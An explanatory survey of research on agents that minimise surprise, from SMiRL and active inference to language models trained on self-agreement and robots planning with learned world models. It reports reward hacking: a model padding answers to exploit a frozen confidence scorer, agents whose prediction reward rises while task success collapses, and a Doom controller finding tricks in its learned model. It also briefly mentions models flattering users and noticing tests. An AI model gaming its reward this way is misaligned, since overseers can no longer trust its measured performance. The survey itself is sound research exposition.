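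Designers can influence what a SMiRL agent finds familiar by adding chosen states to its density model before an episode. When Berseth and colleagues added a Tetris board with a checkerboard pattern, the agent built similar boards. The added states act like prior preferences, but their influence shrinks as the agent adds its own experience to the model.

### A maze and some butterflies

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested the dark-room prediction directly in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They put agents in two simple worlds, a maze where nothing moved except the agent and a field of butterflies that flew about at random. The agents could score points by reaching a goal in the maze or catching butterflies, but they were not trained on these points.

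The surprise-minimising agent stood still in the maze, but it learned to hunt butterflies, because each one it caught left one fewer moving object to surprise it. A surprise-maximising agent found the goal in the maze but avoided the butterflies so that they would keep moving.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two objectives before each episode. Afterwards, it receives a score for how much it changed the entropy of its observations compared with an agent acting at random:

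feedback = |H − H_random| / |H_random|

Suppose a random agent in a maze has an entropy of 50. If minimising surprise lowers this to 48, the feedback is 0.04, and if maximising surprise raises it to 80, the feedback is 0.6. The agent will come to maximise surprise, though it will still occasionally try minimising it in case its early results were misleading.

The switching agent reached the goal in the maze and survived in Tetris. On a large field of 32 by 32 squares, it learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies, but on a field of 10 by 10 squares it learned to avoid them. A random agent already catches most of the butterflies on a small field, so keeping them alive changes the entropy about as much as catching the rest. The switching agent also learned to avoid butterflies on a large field crowded with them. The rule selects the objective that gives the agent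 more influence over entropy, which may not be the one that scores more points.

In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, random agents and agents trained on the game's score had similar entropy, so neither minimising nor maximising surprise was a useful guide to playing well. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the surprise-minimising agent scored zero. The switching agent did slightly better than the one that always maximised surprise, but worse than an agent trained on the score.

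### The noisy television

Agents that seek novelty have a problem of their own. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may stop in front of a television showing static, because each new pattern is as unpredictable as the last. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, derive this noisy-television problem and the dark-room problem from the same equation. It applies when an agent's observation always reveals which room it is in:

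entropy of observations = average entropy within the rooms visited + entropy of the choice of room

Suppose a building has three unchanging rooms and a fourth with a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step. Observations in the television room have an entropy of 10 bits, and those in each other room have none. An agent that stays in one quiet room has a total observation entropy of 0 bits, the lowest possible. If it divides its time equally among the four rooms, the total is 4.5 bits, with 2.5 from the television and 2 from the differences between rooms. Staying with the television gives 10 bits. The total is highest when the agent spends about 99.7% of its time there, so neither minimising nor maximising entropy makes it explore the building.

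In Fickinger and colleagues' method, Adversarial Surprise, two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns reward for familiar observations, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy earns reward for any surprise that occurs during the Control policy's turn. The Explore policy earns little by leaving the body beside the television if the Control policy can walk to a quiet room in time. It earns more by leading the body to different parts of the building, so that the Control policy ends up in different quiet rooms. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the agent will come within one turn's walk of every state if a quiet room is always within reach and certain other conditions hold.

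In experiments by Fickinger and colleagues, some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The lights distracted RND agents, while Adversarial Surprise agents visited every room during training. Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times but reported only the best three runs, which makes the results look better than they would across all six.

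The SMiRL agents were active in another test, where they learned to press a switch that stopped the lights from changing. They learned this about as often as the Adversarial Surprise agents did, while RND agents never learned it. Competition led to a more elaborate solution when an open door connected a quiet room to a noisy one. The Control policy first learned to walk to the quiet room. The Explore policy responded by going back to the noisy room and moving as far from the door as possible. The Control policy then learned to lock the door while in the quiet room, which made the room a better dark room and took more skill than finding one.

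Fickinger and colleagues also disagree with Hugessen and colleagues about Freeway. They found that SMiRL did well in the game and attribute this to the agent avoiding the cars. The two groups used different learning algorithms and processed the screen differently, so a surprise-minimising agent's performance can depend on technical choices as well as on the game.

### Learning to like the hole

The agents described so far prefer whatever they have seen in the current episode. Active-inference agents can also build up preferences over many episodes. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, studied this with FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of nine squares to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The agent scores 100 for reaching the frisbee and 0 for falling into the hole.

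The agent averaged 99.9 points with fixed preferences for the frisbee and against the hole. It still averaged 98.9 when the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times. An agent with no preferences averaged 50, because finding the hole was just as informative as finding the frisbee.

Sajid and colleagues then let agents learn their preferences by counting the outcomes they met, much as the kitchen agent learned to prefer darkness by counting evenings. An agent that happened to keep falling into the hole came to prefer the hole, and one that kept finding the frisbee came to prefer the frisbee. Agents form a habit especially easily with the hole because they can't climb out of it.

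Curiosity delayed this process but did not prevent it. In another simulation, the agent was learning about the lake as well as its own preferences, so every unfamiliar square attracted it at first. This attraction faded as it learned more, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues consider such an agent successful because, in their view, an agent aims to behave consistently. They accept that a designer who wanted it to reach the frisbee would find this undesirable.

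### Bad bootstraps

Good preferences don't help if the agent is wrong about how to satisfy them. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) simulated a bacterium searching for food. At each step it senses only whether it is facing up or down a chemical gradient, and it can either run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It has a fixed preference for facing up the gradient. It has to learn that running usually keeps it facing that way, while tumbling may not.

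Tschantz and colleagues compared four kinds of agent that differed in how they chose actions during learning. One pursued only the preferred observation, one sought only information, one combined the two as expected free energy does, and one acted at random. They then tested what each agent had learned by starting it 400 units from the food and letting it move for 1,000 steps. All the agents used expected free energy during the test, so any differences came from their learned models.

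After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the agents that had pursued only their goal failed to get even 50 units closer to the food. All the agents that had learned in the other three ways succeeded. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference. Tschantz and colleagues call this failure a "bad bootstrap". They examined one of the failed agents and found that it believed tumbling was better than running even when it already faced the food. It therefore tumbled constantly and never got the evidence that would have corrected this belief.

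Prediction error would not have revealed the problem. The purely goal-directed agents had the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they chose, because they rarely tried the actions they were wrong about.

Seeking information fixed the mistake. When Tschantz and colleagues gave a faulty model to an agent that used expected free energy, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little more to learn from tumbling. It then tried running, found that this kept it facing the food, and continued to run. In this small world, agents learned just as much from random actions, but in a larger simulation, deliberately seeking information produced much more accurate models.

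### Prediction rewards for language models

More recent studies have applied similar rewards to agents with learned world models and to language models. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares reinforcement-learning agents with real mice, which tend to wait and gather information when they can't see a predator or are entering a new area. To encourage similar caution in the agents, the paper adapts SMiRL by using a world model's prediction error as the measure of surprise. It attributes the method's limitations to penalising surprise at every step, which discourages harmless surprises along with dangerous ones.

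Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found dark-room behaviour in language models playing ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. At each step, the model predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the answers. The model received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over an episode, so the total prediction reward could never exceed 0.1. Completing the chore earned 10, so the prediction reward looked too small to do harm.

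The trouble came from a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of two attempts succeeds and earns 10 while the other fails and earns 0, their adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If both fail but earn 0.03 and 0.01 for their predictions, the adjusted rewards are the same, and making the prediction reward ten times smaller would not change them. Wang's software compared individual steps instead of whole attempts, which could amplify small differences even more.

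When every attempt in a group failed, training therefore strongly favoured predictable behaviour. The model drifted towards familiar situations and failed more often, which produced even more groups with no successful attempts. Prediction accuracy rose to 100% while the success rate fell to almost zero. The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters, tested on 140 games.

| Training | Tasks solved |
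|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO, prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

The success rates of the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models also fell to zero. The two larger models improved at first. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 34% of its test games after 25 training steps, but none by step 85. Once a model had collapsed, neither further training nor removing the division restored its performance. When a model predicts perfectly and always fails, the training method has very little to distinguish one attempt from another.

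Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied just as much. Success dropped to about 23%, but the model did not collapse completely. Amplified noise is harmful by itself, but in these experiments the model collapsed completely only when it could increase the reward through its own predictions.

Wang tested only Qwen3 models and ran many of the variations only once. The central result is better supported, because the collapse occurred in eleven runs with different settings. It also occurred in a simulated online shop, where the success rate fell from about 60% to 1%. Several training methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation avoided the collapse.

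Che and colleagues had also rewarded a language model for predicting observations in ALFWorld, and its success rose. But their model learned to predict before it played, so it could not improve its score by playing more predictably. Both their results and Wang's suggest that accurate predictions may not be what helps. When Wang's 4-billion-parameter models practised writing out the correct predictions as a separate exercise, without a prediction reward, success rose to between 52% and 69% in three runs. A model that practised writing random words in the same format reached 87%. With 8 billion parameters, practising the correct predictions led to 85% success in one run but reduced it to zero in two others, so a model can collapse even without a prediction reward.

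### When avoiding surprise takes skill

Suppose a loose shutter bangs at random and causes 1 bit of surprise per step. Fastening it requires unfamiliar movements that cause 15 bits of surprise in total. An agent that minimises surprise over 500 steps should fasten the shutter, because leaving it loose would cause 500 bits. Over 10 steps, the agent should leave it alone. If someone has already fastened the shutter, the agent has nothing to do, like Hugessen and colleagues' agent in the maze.

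If the agent can also reach a soundproof cupboard for a penalty of 6 bits, hiding there is better than fastening the shutter, however long the episode lasts. An unstable world therefore leads to useful skills only if the agent has no way to avoid the disturbance with a smaller penalty. In Tetris and the butterfly field, the agent sees the whole board or field, so it can't look away from the disorder. Fickinger and colleagues' agents saw only their immediate surroundings, so they could avoid the disorder by facing a wall. Ending an episode early is another way to avoid it.

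Whether the agent stays in the cupboard depends as much on its objective as on its environment. If its preferences adapt to its experience, the cupboard becomes more attractive as it spends time there. A fixed preference for a fastened shutter removes that incentive, but the agent may still fail to fasten the shutter if it wrongly believes the latch is broken and never tries it. It needs something that makes it test its beliefs, such as a reward for information or occasional random actions.

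In Wang's experiments, the same prediction reward led to complete failure or did little harm, depending on whether the training method divided by the standard deviation. The reward formula alone is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do. A designer who adds a small reward for predictability to a larger task reward has to check how much each contributes after rescaling, especially while the agent is still failing at the task.

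## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In the household game, language models collapsed even though a program checked their predictions against what happened. Researchers have also trained language models with no outside check. The model attempts each problem several times, and its reward depends on how confident it was or how well its attempts agree. Models trained this way often improve at first and then get worse.

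### Rewards without correct answers

Companies usually train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Supplying the correct answers is expensive, and it may be impossible for problems beyond human experts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards that come from the model itself. Some measure its confidence and others measure agreement among its answers.

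A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a response *y* of T tokens, with a vocabulary of V tokens and probabilities p_t before token *t*, four confidence rewards are:

self-certainty = −(1 / TV) Σ_t Σ_j log [V p_t(j)]

token-level entropy reward = −(1 / T) Σ_t H(p_t)

trajectory-level entropy reward = (1 / T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t)

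probability reward = p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T)

Here *j* runs over the vocabulary and H is the entropy. Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it grows as the model assigns some tokens very low probability. The trajectory-level reward is the negative of the average surprise of the model's own words.

These measures can rank predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and compare a prediction with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 to one with 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. An entropy reward favours the first, where one token is much likelier than the rest, because its entropy is lower (0.85 bits against 1.14). Self-certainty is higher for the second (1.84 bits against 1.30), even though two tokens are equally likely, because the other two have probabilities of only 0.01.

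The majority-vote reward ignores these probabilities and looks only at final answers:

reward = 1 if the response gives the most common answer in its group, and 0 otherwise

The group consists of the model's responses to the same problem. The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without using their answers.

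### A wrong majority among eight samples

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. In eight attempts, the model answers 15 four times, 12 three times and 10 once. Each 15 receives a reward of 1 and the other answers receive 0, so only the 10 is rewarded correctly. GRPO's rescaling within the group turns these rewards into +1 and −1, so training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

A wrong majority does less harm when the answers are scattered. If the model answers 15 twice and gives 12, 10, 9, 20, 7 and 3 once each, and one of those six is correct, then the other five wrong answers rightly get no reward. *TTA-Vid* (2026), which adapts video models in this way, uses similar reasoning to explain why an incorrect majority can still guide learning. But the only answer rewarded, 15, is wrong. The model may recover because a two-to-one lead can easily disappear in the next round.

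The vote also discards information about how the other answers were distributed. A group with four 15s and three 12s gets the same label as a group with four 15s and four other answers that appear once each, although 12 has nearly as many votes as 15 in the first group. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this loss and notes that the most common answer is often wrong on hard problems.

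Taking more samples does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error: the answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or a small group of samples may not show which answer that is. More samples reduce the second error, but they make a wrong vote more likely when the model favours a wrong answer. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among 9 samples is wrong about 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a confident wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside information, because it looks the same as a confident correct one. Their method addresses the second error by making training more cautious when the vote is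 close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the results with those from training on correct answers and on majority votes. The table gives scores for the 3-billion-parameter model.

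| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well there but much better on code, which was not part of the training. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 53% on MATH500. Before training, it often responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give a normal answer.

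Training on self-certainty also raised scores faster at first. After 10 updates, the larger model scored 61.8% on MATH500 when trained on self-certainty and 59.6% when trained on correct answers. But the self-certainty version then stopped improving and finished at 61.2%, while the other reached 63.6%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to exploit the self-certainty score. When a frozen copy of the original model calculated the score, the model being trained began, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained calculated the score itself, so that the scoring changed during training. They conclude that this online form of self-certainty prevents such exploitation.

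The experiment shows only that the online score avoided one trick that worked against a frozen scorer, and that training remained stable for as long as the experiment ran. Longer training or a different task could still produce another failure.

### Different rewards, different failures

He and colleagues compared five rewards on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the settings separately for each reward.

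| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Responses filled with repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Responses filled with repetition |

The formulas help explain these patterns. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, each below 1, so long responses score badly. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. The entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. Suppose the first 10 tokens each have a probability of one half, or 1 bit of surprise. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 10 tokens with almost no surprise, the average surprise falls to about half a bit and the reward rises.

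Training with self-certainty or majority voting as the reward did not collapse within one pass through the problems, which fits the stability Zhao and colleagues saw. With majority voting, the model at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for changing the model, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

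The starting model also matters. In another comparison, a Qwen base model gave almost entirely wrong rewards by update 200, while a version already trained on worked examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Both Llama models tested eventually collapsed.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found that training failed faster in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using four confidence rewards: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens at update 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at update 100, depending on the reward. A model rewarded for passing real tests still wrote about 5,300 tokens.

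The shorter responses contained much less reasoning and more repetition. On a test of new programming problems, the model trained on token-level entropy reached 16.6% after 30 updates, slightly above the 15.4% that training with real tests produced after 100. Scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score under self-certainty fell to 9.3% by update 200. Some of the early gain may have come from the shortening itself, because the original model probably ran out of space on many problems under the 8,192-token limit.

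All four rewards are averages over the response, so multiplying probabilities can't explain the shortening. He et al. had suggested that averaging would probably reduce the bias towards short responses, but Jin et al. found severe shortening anyway. The same entropy rewards led one model to pad its responses and another to cut them short.

### Why the most frequent answer takes over

He and colleagues prove that majority voting drives a model towards its most frequent answer. Their proof concerns a single problem. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives that answer. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The best response to this trade-off multiplies the reference probability of each rewarded response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to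 1. Writing α for e^(1/β), this gives

best p = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by α. One real update covers only part of the distance, a fraction η:

new p = p + η (best p − p)

The updated model then becomes the reference for the next update. If ε = 1 − p is the probability of giving any other answer, substitution gives

new ε = ε × [1 − η(α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p)]

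Because α is greater than 1, the factor in square brackets is less than 1. So ε shrinks and *p* grows, and a larger *p* makes the factor even smaller. As long as η never falls below some positive minimum, ε approaches zero at least geometrically.

In the eight-sample example, suppose the model's true probabilities are 1/2 for 15, 3/8 for 12 and 1/8 for 10. If α is 2 and every update runs to completion, the probability of 15 rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. After ten updates, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of 15, and the probability of 12, the correct answer, has fallen from 37.5% to less than 0.1%.

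The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote. This is reasonable with many samples, but with eight, the winner can easily change between votes when two answers are close. He et al. checked the assumption on four problems, using 1,024 samples for each. The leading answer on each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples. It stayed in the lead throughout and had more than 98% after 50 updates.

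In the proof, the reference model also changes with each update. If it stayed fixed at the original model, the odds could grow only by a factor of α in total. That limit would offer little protection in practice. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives TTRL's penalty a weight of 0.001, and with β at that value, α would be e^1000.

Training with a confidence reward amplified existing preferences in much the same way. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 3 of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

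### Many problems and one answer

A model can become more accurate by becoming more certain. Suppose a model faces ten problems and gives its most common answer to each one 60% of the time. That answer is right on seven problems, and on the other three the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time. Its average accuracy on one attempt is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. If that answer were right on only three problems, the same training would lower accuracy slightly, from 32% to 30%.

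This explains the early gains, but not the later collapse. If the model settled on its original most common answer to each problem, accuracy in the first case would stay at 70%, but in the worst runs it fell almost to zero.

The number of training problems affects whether a model collapses. In experiments by He and colleagues, all run for 600 updates, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on a test of 40 problems, as TTRL does, also worked well.

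Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers, plus and minus, the logarithm of the odds of plus on problem *i* is

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i belongs to one problem, and *v* is a bias that affects all of them, such as a liking for a certain number or format. The number λ sets how strongly the shared bias affects each problem. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is proportional to

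F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where *p* is the probability of plus. The push is zero at one half and otherwise strengthens whichever answer is ahead.

With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training, so the model settles on answers more slowly as N grows. Every problem updates the shared bias, so adding problems does not slow its training. At first, updates from problems where the model favours plus may cancel out those from problems where it favours minus. But a small shared bias towards plus strengthens the updates towards plus and weakens those towards minus, so the bias grows. This continues while the model gives its favourite answers a probability below about 79%. Above that, the shared bias shrinks.

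When there are few problems, each one settles on its own answer before the shared bias can grow much, but with many problems the bias has time to overturn the minority, and every problem ends with the same answer. Ding derives a critical number of problems that falls to about a quarter when λ doubles, apart from a small correction, and simulations matched this result.

Ding also trained a small neural network of the type used for language models. Removing the shared bias prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A reward for keeping answers varied across the batch also suppressed that bias, but another shared pattern replaced it and accuracy still fell. The theory correctly ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse.

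Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when most of the answers it learns from are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong, then trained the model on those answers. It became more confident in its mistakes, yet it improved on two other mathematics tests. Something besides the answers must have helped, much as training on wrong observations helped Che and colleagues' household agent. One explanation that He and colleagues discuss is that early training teaches the model to present its answers in the right format.

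### When exploration prevents collapse

An obvious remedy is to encourage the model to keep trying different answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out when such exploration prevents collapse and when it only delays it. They define exploration as anything in the reward or training objective that keeps the model's probabilities spread across answers.

In their simplest model, there are *n* possible answers to one problem. A response earns the probability that another response would agree with it, and exploration pulls all the answers towards equal probability with weight *c*. There are three cases:

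- If *c* is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to one leading answer.
- If *c* is above n / (4(n − 1)), the answers always become equally likely.
- Between these values, the result depends on where the model starts.

With ten answers, the boundaries for *c* are 0.1 and about 0.28. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the nine answers behind the leading one are equally likely. The leading answer loses its lead if its probability starts below 23.5%, but if it starts above that, its probability grows to 76.5%. Preventing collapse is therefore easiest early in training. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes only how fast the collapse happens.

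A second method gives a bonus for rare answers. If an answer appears in a share *s* of the responses, its bonus is −*c* log *s*. Suppose a group of G responses has nearly collapsed, with one dissenter. The majority reward gives the leading answer an advantage of 1, and the bonus gives the dissenter an advantage of *c* log(G − 1). The dissenter comes out ahead only if

c > 1 / log(G − 1)

For groups of eight, using natural logarithms, the threshold is 0.514.

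GRPO's division by the standard deviation can raise this threshold. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the majority's advantage. If the program adds the bonus after this step, the bonus has to be about three times larger. Adding it before the division scales both and leaves the threshold unchanged.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's top answer was initially wrong on half. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems after 200 updates. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, it collapsed on less than 2% in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference.

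The early bonus made the responses more varied but single attempts less accurate. With the bonus, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 71.0% of problems, against 56.1% without it, but a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time, against 48.1%. When a separate model chose one of 32 responses as the best, its choice was correct 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it. Its choices were most accurate, at 60.3%, when the responses came from the untrained model.

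Exploration that treats all answers alike also cannot correct a wrong majority answer. In Hwang and Hwang's model, it never changes the ranking of the answers, so 12 can keep appearing in the samples without overtaking 15. Once 12 has vanished from the samples, even a perfect checker could not choose it. This danger is the "extinction" in the title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Overturning the majority requires something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a calculator or a program that runs the model's code.

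### Agreement across different questions

A majority vote compares answers to the same question, whereas Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to agree across related questions. They call this self-consistency and think its absence causes many familiar failures. For example, a model may change its assessment of an essay when the user claims to have written it. Each assessment can look reasonable alone, so the fault appears only when someone compares them.

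Pres and colleagues' general objective uses a function φ that scores a set of questions and answers together, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training raises the expected value of φ. The designer does not need to know the correct answers, and they argue that checking whether two answers agree is often much easier than producing good ones. They also want models to describe their own behaviour accurately, for example by predicting which requests they would refuse.

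Comparing a model's answers to different questions can expose mistakes that a vote would miss. Suppose a model answers that 91 is prime, but also that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Training for consistency would force one of these answers to change. The model could correctly change the first, since 91 is 7 times 13, or wrongly change the second. Either change would make the answers consistent, so consistency alone does not make the model right.

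Pres and colleagues warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far it can change the model. They also expect that consistency training may harm performance on tasks in which answers should vary with context, and they cite a study in which it made some models more inclined to flatter users. On conceptual grounds, they worry about persuasive but false explanations, and that a stable self-image might help a model notice when people are testing it. They think models that can describe themselves reliably would probably be easier to oversee overall, but they have not yet shown this experimentally.

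### The comparison with a dark room

A model trained on its own majority answer resembles the kitchen agent that came to prefer darkness by counting dark evenings. Both produce their own target and strengthen it by acting on it. The trajectory-level reward has the same form as SMiRL's, but it applies to the words the model has just written instead of the situation an agent has reached.

That difference weakens the analogy. An agent enters a dark room to control what reaches its senses. In this kind of training, a program supplies the problems, and the language model cannot request easier ones or avoid any. Its responses become more predictable while its input stays as varied as before. The closest parallel is the extreme collapse that Ding describes, in which the model still receives different problems but gives them all the same answer.

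The lamp agent learned what the lamp could do by turning the dial at random and observing the light. A model that explores by answering 12 instead of 15 learns nothing about which is correct, because the reward depends only on its other answers. No answer it could give would produce evidence against its most common one, so its behaviour isn't self-confirming in the usual sense of avoiding such evidence.

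Another difference is that a dark room offers only predictability, while the answers a model gives most often may contain real knowledge. These answers come from earlier training on text about the world, and on many problems they are right more often than a single attempt. Rewarding agreement can bring out this knowledge, which is why accuracy often rises at first.

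## Controllers that exploit errors in a learned world model

A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself receives no evidence that could correct it. A robot with a world model can also go wrong, even though it learned the model from real observations and a person gives it a target. When it searches for actions whose predicted result matches the target, it may find actions for which the prediction is wrong.

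The lamp agent made this mistake once and then corrected its model. Many current robots stop learning before they start planning, so planning can make the motor error very small while the prediction error stays large.

### Why a search finds mistakes

Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans for putting a cup on a shelf, and 10 of them would work. Its world model correctly predicts success for those 10 and failure for 98% of the others. It wrongly predicts success for the about 20 remaining plans, so two-thirds of the plans that look successful would fail.

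The robot then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, where cost is the distance between the outcome and the target. For every plan,

predicted cost = true cost + model error

A plan can therefore look good because it is good or because the error happens to be negative. If true costs and errors vary independently and both follow bell curves, the average share of a predicted difference between two plans that is real is

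real share = variance of true cost / (variance of true cost + variance of error)

At first the plans differ a lot. If the standard deviation is 2 for the true costs and 1 for the errors, 80% of any apparent improvement is real. As the search discards bad plans, the remaining ones become more alike. Once the standard deviation of their true costs has fallen to 1, only half of any apparent improvement is real.

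In this simple case, more searching helps less and less but does no harm. It becomes harmful if the errors grow as the search continues, for example because the plans with the lowest predicted costs use actions that were rare in the training data.

### A version of Doom without fireballs

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the best-known case in their 2018 paper *World Models*. In their version of the game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

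Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next image's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some simulated games. In others, it moved so that fireballs disappeared as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the predictor's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find, just as reading a game's memory would make it easier for a player to cheat.

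The predictor gives probabilities for several possible next states, and the program picks one, with more randomness at higher temperatures. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
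| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game were slightly worse than random.

Randomness helped in two ways. At a temperature of 0.1, the learned game almost never switched from a state without fireballs to one with them, whatever the player did, so the controller could get a high score without learning to dodge or finding a trick. At higher temperatures, the monsters did fire, and tricks became less reliable because a movement that removed a fireball once might not work the next time. Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less.

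Scores in the learned game were highest where real performance was worst, so they would have been a bad guide to choosing the temperature. Finding the best setting required testing in the real game.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Some recent robots plan towards a picture of the result they should produce. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that learned from a large collection of videos to turn images into features, which are lists of numbers describing what an image contains. A second network then learned from about 62 hours of robot video to predict how a movement of the arm changes these features. To choose actions *a*, the robot minimises

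cost(a) = |predicted features after a − features of the goal picture|

This is the motor error, measured in features. The robot searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Like Yan and colleagues' planner, the robot carries out only the first action before planning again.

The researchers tested the method on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arms reached the right position in every trial. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials, but also needed pictures of the intermediate steps for that task. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same kind of planning with models of several sizes.

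Planning again after each action lets the robot correct for the model's errors. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but the model gave the lowest cost to a movement of about 5. The robot can take a new picture and make up the difference on its next move. The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the model's training data.

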